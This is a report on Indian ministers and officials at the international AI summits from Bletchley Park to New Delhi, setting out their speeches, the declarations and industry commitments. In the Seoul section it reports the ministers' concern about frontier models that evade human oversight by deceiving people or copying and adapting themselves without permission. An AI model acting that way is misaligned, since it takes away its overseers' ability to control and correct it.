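# India's ministers and officials at the international AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

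## 2023: Rajeev Chandrasekhar at Bletchley Park and the GPAI summit in New Delhi

At the AI summits, governments discuss the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva, as digitalswitzerland announced in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The joint texts that governments endorse at the summits state intentions and are not legally binding.

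India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for AI policy, as well as semiconductor manufacturing, internet governance and digital public services. In 2023 it had two ministers under Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Ashwini Vaishnaw was the cabinet minister and also ran railways and communications. Rajeev Chandrasekhar was minister of state, a junior minister who ranks below the cabinet minister, and also held the skills and entrepreneurship portfolio. Chandrasekhar went to Bletchley Park. S. Krishnan became the ministry's secretary, its most senior civil servant, on 11 September 2023, according to *S Krishnan*, a profile by the industry association SEMI. Abhishek Singh was then head of the National e-Governance Division, which works on digital government. By the following year he was an additional secretary at MeitY, the title under which he signed a report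 for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, 2024).

On 5 April 2023, seven months before Bletchley, MeitY told parliament that it planned no AI law. Vaishnaw's written reply, reported in Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023), acknowledged the risks of biased decisions, loss of privacy, opaque systems and unclear responsibility when AI causes harm. His remedy was for government agencies to standardise and promote responsible practice. The policy was less settled than the reply suggested. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) note in *India’s Advance on AI Regulation* that at around the same time MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to regulating "high-risk AI systems". They describe a government that had swung between hands-off and interventionist approaches since 2022 because people inside it disagreed,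 though they say MeitY itself favoured a light touch.

### Chandrasekhar's speech at Bletchley Park

Chandrasekhar's main argument to the opening plenary on 1 November was that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation over the previous ten to fifteen years, and that this had led to the toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation of social media. He said India did not want to repeat that with AI. The fullest account is ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), a news agency report. The Indian government's own release, which Keekli's *AI Safety Summit 2023* reproduces, has the same argument without the word "weaponisation". The argument implies that governments should act early on AI, but neither account has Chandrasekhar proposing a licence, a regulator or a test that an AI model must pass.

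Chandrasekhar did ask for accountability for user harm, the Indian government's term for injury to people who use digital services, for example through deception, abuse or misinformation. ThePrint's muddled wording seems to place the duty on "those who use the platform". The Morung Express' *We should not let AI spread misinformation* correctly places it on platforms, which must answer for their users' safety whether the harm comes from AI or from the internet at large. His demand therefore falls on the company that runs a service, while the British hosts were worried mainly about the developer of a very capable model. Sometimes the two are the same company, but the duties are different. A platform can take down a deepfake after a complaint, while a developer has to find out before release whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

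Chandrasekhar repeated a view he credited to Modi, that a coalition of nations, and not "just one or two countries", should shape the future of technology and the institutions that regulate it. He did not name the countries. He also wanted those institutions to be "less episodic", which could be read as a mild criticism of the summit itself, since summits are held only occasionally.

Chandrasekhar said he did not understand the phrase "AI for good" and asked, "Is there an AI for bad?" He argued that the future of technology must always be for the good, so the label adds nothing. The remark was a little impolite, because the UN has a programme of that name and the summit's fifth official objective was to show how safe development would let AI "be used for good globally". But he objected only to the label. According to the government's release from the same day, he said AI should serve only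 the good, and the next day he spoke of using it "for the greater good".

Chandrasekhar also promoted India's digital economy, which by his figures was growing two and a half to three times as fast as the rest of GDP. He called AI a "kinetic enabler" of that economy.

The speech differed from Vaishnaw's April reply more in tone than in substance. In April the government had said it would not regulate the growth of AI, while in November its junior minister said that regulation must keep up, and a listener who knew only the speech would have expected legislation. But Chandrasekhar announced no Indian AI law at Bletchley. When members of parliament asked him on 6 December about plans for AI, his written answer, MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), cited laws that India already had as the means of protecting people from user harm: the new data protection act, and the Information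 Technology Act with its rules for online platforms. It acknowledged that a framework for emerging technologies needed "guardrails", but named no bill that would supply them. The two ministers' statements are compatible if the Bletchley speech is read as a demand for firm treatment of platforms at home and for common rules on AI abroad.

### The sessions, the meetings and the Bletchley Declaration

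The summit focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the organisers listed Chandrasekhar for a roundtable on its misuse, chaired by Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne. The chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) record that models of the GPT-4 generation already made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that the danger would grow as models improved and spread. The group concluded that company safeguards were a start, but that governments also had to act, above all on testing. The notes attribute nothing to individual delegates, so Chandrasekhar's contribution to the discussion is unknown.

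On 2 November he took part in two ministerial sessions on next steps for collaboration. One dealt with a shared understanding of frontier risks. In the other, on the opportunities of AI, he talked about better public services, according to India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023), a reprint of the government's second release. Singh was also at Bletchley, according to IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal.

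Between sessions, Chandrasekhar met four counterparts, including Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI. The two discussed user harm and promised to work together on it in the coming months. Chandrasekhar also discussed training, semiconductors and cybersecurity with Ed Husic of Australia. He told Dara Calleary of Ireland that India was worried because more than 800 million Indians were online and had already seen harm from deepfakes and disinformation.

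Chandrasekhar's meeting with Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation, is the most informative because he said there who belonged in his coalition. He wanted "democratic nations" to agree on the "do's and don'ts of AI" within an institutional framework that would set guardrails for platforms. This coalition would include more than one or two countries but exclude China, which attended Bletchley and endorsed the summit's declaration.

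India was one of the 28 countries that, together with the European Union, endorsed that declaration on 1 November. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) distinguishes the everyday risks of AI, such as unfairness and loss of privacy, from particular risks at the frontier. The signatories agreed that a frontier model could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm if someone deliberately misused it, or if its developers failed to keep it under control and in line with human intent. These risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which frontier systems might amplify.

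The declaration's commitments are much milder than its description of the risks. It says developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and the signatories "encourage" them to be open about how they monitor dangerous capabilities. Governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. India's government had ruled out an AI law in April and could endorse the declaration without contradicting that position.

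The declaration partly matched Chandrasekhar's concerns. It includes deceptive content, disinformation, and help for developing countries that want to build their own AI capacity. It also provides for international cooperation, but through existing forums and further summits rather than the standing institution he had wanted. Its accountability demands match his only loosely, since they apply to model developers and his applied to platforms.

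The largest gap concerns catastrophic harm. In the remarks that the Indian government released from the two days, Chandrasekhar mentioned neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The second release described the declaration as being about aligning AI with human intentions and exploring its full potential, and omitted catastrophic harm. India's signature is therefore weak evidence that its ministers shared the British government's fears about frontier AI. Chandrasekhar was not alone in focusing on other issues. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted present harms, including false narratives around elections, tackled with the same urgency as frontier risks.

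Back in New Delhi on 3 November, Chandrasekhar told reporters that innovation must not get ahead of regulation, but that India had proposed at Bletchley that nobody should demonise technology to the point where "we regulate it out of existence" (The Morung Express, *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*, 2023). He also predicted that a global framework would be in place by the South Korean summit the next year.

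Over the following weeks, Chandrasekhar warned more strongly against overreacting to AI's risks. At Bletchley he had offered a "prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability". In early December, at the Carnegie Global Technology Summit, he said that India would not look at AI "only through the prism of safety and trust", and that governments tend to overreact, according to CIOTechOutlook's *India Should Embrace AI's Potential Says IT Minister* (2023). At another conference that month, in Bengaluru, he recalled telling the Bletchley delegates that their turn to safety was an over-correction, as Storyboard18 reported. In Bengaluru he also called for more accountability from social media companies, saying that the time for self-regulation was long past. He wanted to regulate platforms strictly and AI lightly, a position that is coherent as long as the two are separate but becomes harder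 to maintain as platforms come to run on AI.

### The GPAI summit in New Delhi

India's next chance to shape an international text came within six weeks, at the GPAI summit in New Delhi from 12 to 14 December. This forum suited Chandrasekhar's aims better than Bletchley Park had. GPAI, which is separate from the AI summits, supports expert projects on the responsible use of AI. Its 29 members in 2023 were the European Union and 28 countries, which did not include China.

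Chandrasekhar had twice overstated India's position in GPAI. At Bletchley he spoke of India "in its capacity as the chair", and his written answer to parliament on 6 December called India the "council chair". But Japan was lead chair for 2023. The members had elected India in November 2022 to a three-stage term. The government's own account, Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, lists India as incoming chair in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025. The confusion is understandable, since India had won the election and was hosting the summit. Modi described the roles correctly when he greeted the Japanese minister as the outgoing chair and said that India would preside the following year.

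In his opening address on 12 December, available in full on the prime minister's website, PMIndia, Modi sounded more alarmed than Chandrasekhar had in England. He began with AI's benefits, saying that a chatbot was helping farmers follow their applications and payments, that AI would transform health care, and that a national AI mission would soon provide computing power for Indian start-ups. He warned that unequal access to technology had deepened inequality in the last century and said that AI must not do the same. He argued that the countries of the Global South would accept AI if they had a crucial part in developing it.

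He then warned that AI could be the greatest tool of development in the twenty-first century but could also "play the greatest role in destroying" the century. The dangers he listed included deepfakes, cyberattacks, data theft, and terrorists getting hold of AI tools or AI-equipped weapons.

The prime minister wanted a global framework for the ethical use of AI, modelled on international agreements in other fields, with "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools". He wanted a deadline for completing it and said that there was not a moment to waste. He also asked how much testing a tool should undergo before it reaches the market, whether a watermark could show that AI had produced a piece of content, and whether auditors could sort AI tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities. The last idea is close to the approach that safety researchers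 favour, in which the strictness of the rules depends on what a model can do. Chandrasekhar, who had been to Bletchley, did not talk about frontier models here.

The ministers met the next day to work on their declaration. Chandrasekhar said the session lasted four and a half hours, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), while The Assam Tribune (2023) reported about five. All 29 members adopted the GPAI New Delhi Declaration, formally titled GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023).

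The declaration reflects little of Modi's alarm. The ministers worry about misinformation and disinformation, lost jobs, opaque or unfair systems, weak safeguards for personal data and intellectual property, and threats to democratic values and human rights. They do not mention terrorists, weapons or catastrophic harm. The declaration sets no protocol for testing frontier models and no deadline for a global framework. The members promise to advance safe AI "within our respective jurisdictions", through regulations, policies or standards "as appropriate", which does not require any government to change its plans. The declaration mentions Bletchley once, in a list of the year's diplomatic efforts to which GPAI had contributed.

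India's influence is clearer in the paragraphs on resources. The ministers recognise a need for "equitable access" to the resources a country needs to build competitive AI, which they list as computing power, good and varied datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. They support India's plan to promote this access during its year as lead chair. This goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to developing countries' capacity in general terms, but it is heavily hedged. Any sharing must comply with intellectual property and data protection law, and the members pledge support for projects without naming a sum. Agriculture, a subject close to the themes of Modi's speech, became a new priority for GPAI's work.

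Chandrasekhar told the press that the declaration would bring AI's benefits to the Global South. The text does not use that term, referring instead to "low and middle-income countries". The ministers promise to help those countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and governance to use AI and manage its risks, and to recruit more of them as members. The second promise mattered because GPAI was made up largely of rich countries. Jain (2023) reported in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* that Senegal joined the steering committee.

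His description of GPAI's own role was also generous. He said the declaration would put the partnership "front and centre" in shaping the governance of AI. The ministers had committed in it to making GPAI a "nodal initiative" with a key role in global cooperation, alongside the G20, the G7, the OECD and the UN. Chandrasekhar hoped that like-minded countries could agree on minimum standards of openness, safety and transparency. He told reporters that some power blocs might dissent, but that once a "vast majority" had settled the minimum it would be easier to deal with the rest, according to Firstpost (2023). Work on those standards had yet to begin. Jain reported that a task force of members would spend the next few months on principles and guardrails, which a mid-term meeting might then discuss. This was a looser plan than the finished framework Chandrasekhar had promised in time for the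 South Korean summit.

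## Seoul and Paris, 2024 to February 2025: how India became co-chair

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It did not produce the global framework that Chandrasekhar had predicted. Attendance was lower than at Bletchley Park and the press took less interest, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety, which brought the agenda closer to what India had been asking for.

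### Two levels in Seoul

On 21 May President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of Britain chaired an online session for leaders. Ministers and officials met in person in Seoul the next day. Each session produced its own text, and India joined only the ministers' text.

The leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on AI safety science. Both texts are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In the statement, the leaders set out to build an international network for safety research, based largely on AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that study and test AI models for dangerous abilities and failures. The members might exchange information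 about models, monitor safety incidents and develop tests together.

India had no such institute at the time and was in the middle of a general election. Either could explain its absence, but the signatories also look like a group of close partners, so India may never have been invited.

A wider group, made up of 27 countries including India, plus the European Union, signed the ministers' statement. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. In Seoul, India therefore endorsed a text on frontier AI without China, whereas both countries had endorsed the one at Bletchley.

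The Seoul ministers were more specific about catastrophic harm than the Bletchley Declaration had been. They recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

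The ministers accepted that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed there that could pose severe risks. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless they were reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" would share good practice and test data, wording that could include countries like India.

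The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". That describes the plan fairly, but in the text the ministers only "recognize", "plan" and have an "ambition", and no government has to change a law. The passage on outside evaluations was especially easy for India to accept, because no Indian company was building frontier models. Even so, the statement is much closer to the testing protocols that Modi had asked for in December 2023 than to anything Chandrasekhar had said at Bletchley.

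India's delegate was a civil servant, Abhishek Singh of MeitY. *High-Level Visits*, the Embassy of India in Seoul's dated list of official trips, records that he came on 21 and 22 May for the ministerial meeting and the AI Global Forum, a South Korean event held alongside it. Japan also sent someone below cabinet rank, parliamentary vice-minister Shoji Nishida. His remarks on testing standards appear in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), which lists India among the governments present but reports nothing that Singh said. The ministerial statement includes themes that India often raises, such as tests suited to different languages and cultures and a larger role for developing countries, but it is unknown whether Singh argued for them.

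### A new junior minister and India's year as GPAI chair

Modi returned to office after the election, and Jitin Prasada replaced Chandrasekhar as minister of state at MeitY. Prasada was also minister of state for commerce and industry. Vaishnaw remained MeitY's cabinet minister, but he gave up the communications portfolio and took on information and broadcasting.

Vaishnaw, Krishnan and Singh, MeitY's three other leading figures on AI, joined Prasada at the Global IndiaAI Summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. India was halfway through its year as GPAI's lead chair, and the event combined GPAI business with promotion of the IndiaAI Mission. The Mission funds computing power, models and skills, and the cabinet had approved it in March with about $1.25 billion. According to GPAI, about 2,000 people attended the summit in person and more than 10,000 online.

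Vaishnaw promised public investment in shared AI platforms that anyone could use to build products and services. He also warned that AI could threaten democratic societies, and wrote in the event's report that no country could work out alone how to use AI responsibly. Prasada focused on the industry. He wanted to "make AI in India and make AI work for India", and his published remarks do not mention risk. Krishnan came closest to Chandrasekhar's old theme, saying it was critical to prevent user harm in all scenarios. He added that AI regulation was still developing around the world, so the Global South could still help shape it.

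In one session, on safety, trust and governance, participants discussed the legal and security implications of AI and argued for open-source technology and accessible datasets, OpenGov Asia reported in *Shaping the Future India Advancing AI Excellence* (2024). These topics were closer to the concerns of a country trying to build an AI industry than to the Seoul ministers' worries about weapons and loss of control. But India did have a link to the rich countries' work on advanced AI. Hiroshi Yoshida, a Japanese vice-minister, said in New Delhi that India had been one of the first to join the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7 and has a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

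The most lasting result of India's year as chair of GPAI was the group's "integrated partnership" with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries to which India does not belong. The two bodies announced the partnership in New Delhi. It included all members of both, 44 countries in total, and was open to other countries that commit to the OECD's recommendation on AI, a set of principles for trustworthy systems. Singh said India had worked on the plan with the OECD, the Global South and GPAI's members.

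Vaishnaw took the agreement as proof of India's leadership. But the agreement fit poorly with the GPAI New Delhi Declaration, which had described GPAI as an independent "nodal initiative". The members recalled that description in the same July 2024 document that tied GPAI to the OECD. GPAI's membership jumped because it added the OECD's members, so the increase did little to fulfil the promise to recruit poorer countries. GPAI still had 44 member countries when its ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Today.

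### France's invitation

France's plans for the third summit were moving away from Bletchley's agenda. By May 2024, French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. India had no visible part in the preparations yet, so it did not cause the change, although the change suited it well.

Emmanuel Macron's office at first announced only that it had invited Modi, calling India a "very important country", Mathew reported in *France hopes to host PM Modi for Artificial Intelligence Summit*. In early January 2025, Macron told a conference of French ambassadors that Modi would come and that France wanted "a dialogue with all powers on AI", according to IANS's *PM Modi to attend AI Summit in France on Feb 10-11*. He named the United States, China, India and the Gulf states as countries with a role.

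*Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump*, an Agence France-Presse report published by Firstpost on 15 January 2025, described India as co-chair. On 24 January the Indian foreign ministry's spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, confirmed that Macron had invited Modi to co-chair the summit and that India had accepted, the news agency ANI reported. It is unclear when Macron first made the offer. The two leaders met three times in 2024, most recently at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November, according to The Free Press Journal's *France To Host AI Summit On Feb 11-12*.

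India's involvement probably began well before the January announcements. Singh and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, co-chaired the summit's working group on AI governance, whose members included 29 states, international organisations, companies and civil society groups. Singh and Verdier wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months, which puts its start in the summer of 2024. Its task was to find points of consensus and map what AI governance needed, from technical standards to safety frameworks. If Singh co-chaired it from the beginning, India was helping to prepare the summit for half a year before the announcement that Modi would co-chair it.

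Singh also took part in a closed-door meeting of French and Indian experts in Bengaluru on 25 January. The participants reviewed policy positions for the Paris summit and looked for areas where the two countries could work together, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*.

### Modi's speeches in Paris

Macron invited Modi to open the leaders' plenary on 11 February. According to the full text on PMIndia, Modi began by saying that an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language. But if someone asks it to draw a person writing with the left hand, he said, it will probably show the right hand, because right-handed writers dominate the training data. It was a good example of how a capable system can inherit a bias that nobody intended. Modi called for good datasets "free from biases", which are hard to build.

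He then called for collective efforts to set governance and standards that would uphold shared values, address risks and build trust. He argued that countries depended on each other too deeply in AI to act alone. Governance, he said, also meant promoting innovation and giving everyone access, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. He wanted countries to pool resources and develop open-source systems, which he said would increase trust and transparency. He did not discuss the main safety objection to open models, that a developer cannot withdraw one after release if people find a dangerous use for it.

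Modi called the loss of jobs AI's "most feared disruption". He answered that technology had never made work disappear but had changed its nature, so governments should invest in training people for new jobs. This is a common argument, but he offered no evidence that AI would follow the historical pattern.

He asked for green power and said that AI models should also need less data and fewer resources. He pointed out that the human brain can compose poetry and design spaceships on less power than most light bulbs use. More efficient models would also favour countries that cannot afford the largest data centres.

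Modi offered India's experience as a model. India had built digital public services for 1.4 billion people at low cost, gave start-ups and researchers affordable access to pooled computing power, and was developing a large language model suited to its diversity. He said India led in "techno-legal" solutions for data privacy, using the government's term for a combination of technical tools and legal rules.

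Near the end of his Paris speech, Modi addressed people who worry that machines will become more intelligent than humans. He replied that nobody but humans "holds the key to our collective future", and that this sense of responsibility must guide them. He did not deny that machines might surpass people, but those who fear such machines doubt that humans would stay in control, and he proposed nothing to ensure that they would. He mentioned cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes, but not terrorists or testing protocols, both of which he had raised in his GPAI speech fourteen months earlier.

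In his short closing address, Modi welcomed two French initiatives, which he called the "AI Foundation" and the "Council for Sustainable AI". The foundation, Current AI, launched with $400 million to support public datasets and open-source tools, and India was among the nine governments backing it. Modi also asked for GPAI to become "truly global" and more inclusive of the Global South, implicitly admitting that India's year in the chair had not achieved this. He then said India would be happy to host the next summit, according to *PM Modi’s Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* on narendramodi.in.

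Macron's office confirmed the choice the same day. Krishnan told reporters that the summit would be held later in 2025 (OdishaBytes, *India to host next global AI summit later this year*), but it took place in February 2026.

Krishnan and the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, briefed the press together in Paris. According to LatestLY's *India keen on innovation driven AI, its responsible use*, Krishnan said India emphasised innovation while paying attention to possible harms and ways to reduce them, and he credited India with bringing AI into the G20's discussions. Tax Management India reported that the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, discussed AI with his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot.

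On 10 February Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, attended a second French-Indian roundtable. MeitY sent a scientist, Abhishek Aggarwal. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads a French centre for AI safety, also attended, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Second India France AI Policy Roundtable*.

### The leaders' statement and its reception

Fifty-eight countries, including India, France and China, signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. They called for a global dialogue on governance, wider access to the technology and measures against market concentration, as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025). They also backed an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use. The statement, as published on the Prime Minister of Canada's website,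 lists bridging digital divides as a priority and supports open AI models that comply with each country's rules. Modi had asked for much of this in his speech, but France had similar aims, so the overlap does not show that India wrote those passages.

Safety appears in the statement mostly as one of several adjectives. In the passage Reuters quoted, the signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

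The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. Washington gave no immediate reason, but Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government also complained that the statement did not go far enough in defining global governance or addressing national security.

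Many safety researchers were disappointed with the Paris summit. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, voiced similar concerns.

The case for the summit's approach was that AI's benefits and everyday uses deserved as much attention as its dangers. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* had promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" and a showcase of 50 public-interest projects. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told delegates that the biggest risk was missing out. Trust and safety was still one of the summit's themes.

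Comparing the Paris statement with the promises made in Seoul strengthens the critics' case. The ministers in Seoul, where Singh represented India, had hoped to bring proposals on thresholds for severe risk to the French summit, but the leaders' statement set no thresholds. France had chosen the broader agenda before India joined it. However, India co-chaired both the summit and its working group on governance, and Modi did not raise the thresholds in either of his speeches.

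## The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, February 2026

India had a year to prepare the fourth summit, which MeitY organised through the IndiaAI Mission. Krishnan oversaw the preparations as the ministry's secretary. Singh, by then also the Mission's chief executive, was a lead organiser.

### Aims and preparation

In CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), Krishnan explained on 8 December 2025 why India had called the event the AI Impact Summit. He said Modi had repeatedly argued that people should not fear AI, so the government had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" and towards what AI could do for human development. But he still wanted the summit to consider how to contain AI's negative effects.

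His reasons were mostly economic. He argued that AI threatens white-collar work and that India has proportionally fewer white-collar jobs than rich countries, so Indians see AI more as an opportunity than a threat. This is less reassuring for India's large IT industry, where he himself said companies were adopting AI fastest. In a September speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, he had said AI was probably the last chance for the countries of the Global South to grow rich before they grow old.

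The summit's three themes were people, planet and progress. Seven working groups under these themes dealt with skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic growth. About 14 other countries co-chaired the groups with India. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, said the Safe and Trusted AI group aimed for trusted systems with transparency, accountability and "shared safeguards for innovation". Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the group with Brazil and Japan. He later defended the group's work in a podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026).

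Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official, gave different interviewers slightly different lists of the summit's goals, neither of which included safety. In Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, he listed using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as the world's provider of AI services, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms. In Voice&Data's *India AI Impact Summit*, he included raising capital for Indian start-ups so that talented founders would not move to the West.

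Singh did tell Transformer that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table". He accepted that the risks were real, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But he thought the conversation had moved on from Bletchley Park because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about future models. As Transformer pointed out, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

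### The speeches, the company commitments and the money

The summit ran from 16 to 21 February at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. According to the foreign ministry's spokesman, 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial delegations came, and 100 countries took part (News On AIR, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement*, 2026). Emmanuel Macron and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke at the opening ceremony on 19 February. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind also attended.

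Unlike the closed meeting at Bletchley, the New Delhi summit was open to the public. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) puts attendance at 300,000, while an official statement reported in *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (The Morung Express, 2026) puts it at about 600,000.

PMINDIA published Modi's inaugural address in full as *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Modi compared AI to nuclear power, which had shown both destructive force and positive uses. He said people should give AI "the open sky" but keep command in their own hands, as a driver does when a navigation device suggests a route. The navigation comparison suits a chatbot better than an AI agent, which chooses its own steps and carries them out. Modi did not explain how people would keep command of agents.

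He summed up India's vision in an acronym, MANAV, which means "human". It stands for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI. By accountable governance he meant "transparent rules and robust oversight", though he did not name an institution to provide them. He defined sovereignty to mean that data belongs to those who generate it, who could be citizens, companies or the country as a whole.

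Modi said that AI must not be a monopoly. Without naming them, he criticised countries and companies that regard AI as a strategic asset and develop it in secret. He argued that if developers shared their code, millions of young people could make it safer. In Paris he had recommended open-source systems for their transparency, and now he presented openness as a safety measure too.

His specific safety requests concerned everyday harms. He wanted watermarks and authenticity labels on digital content, like the nutrition labels on food, and AI that was safe for children. He then said that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and that India saw fortune. As in Paris, he did not mention terrorists or testing protocols for frontier models.

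Vaishnaw spoke more directly about risk the same day, when he announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies. He called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for human safety and dignity to be central to AI, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Ravindran later said that two companies, which he did not name, had declined to sign.

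In the first commitment, the companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Singh had hoped that companies would share usage data with governments to help them plan retraining, and he was still negotiating a week before the summit.

In the second commitment, the companies promised better testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. This could make models safer as well as more useful, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developer has tested less. But neither commitment requires a company to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. Frontier developers had made commitments on safety testing at the Seoul summit. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi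 Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell still thought it "a good sign" that there were any commitments, and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

Before the summit, Krishnan told Rudra and Dua of Elets News Network, "This is not an investment summit". He expected investment only as a by-product. But at the closing press conference, Vaishnaw said that infrastructure pledges had passed $250 billion and that venture capital investors had committed about $20 billion more. The official statement of 2 March, however, gave a total of over $200 billion.

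Two Indian conglomerates pledged much of the money, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion within two years, according to Nolan. Given those timetables, other investors would have to provide most of it, or the two groups would have to spend early. By comparison, US technology giants expected to spend more than $630 billion in 2026 alone, according to the NBC News report *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. The government's own contribution was 20,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, on top of the 38,000 that the IndiaAI Mission already offered.

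### The AI Impact Declaration

The governments' joint declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published in full, has a section on each working group's subject. The safety group was called Safe and Trusted AI, but the heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The words "safe", "safety", "risk", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear anywhere in the text. Even the leaders' statement in Paris had kept "safe" in its list of adjectives.

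The change of word matters because "security" usually means protecting a system from attackers, while "safety" also covers harm the system causes even when no one attacks it. The drafters may have wanted a word that the United States would accept. The US government had already taken "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In the first of the section's two paragraphs, the participants call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational" to building trust and to getting the most from the technology. They note that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognise the importance of secure AI systems, voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. In the second paragraph, they recognise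 the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, and its guidance note.

India endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi text. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI and gave developers a special responsibility for safety, but the New Delhi text has no equivalent of either. Since neither text is binding, the difference is in what the governments were willing to acknowledge.

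The declaration uses weak verbs throughout. Participants "take note" of most of the summit's products, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful uses. In diplomatic language, "take note" usually expresses neither approval nor disapproval. They "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons, which is slightly warmer, but the same sentence calls it "voluntary and non-binding". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) correctly reported that there were no concrete commitments.

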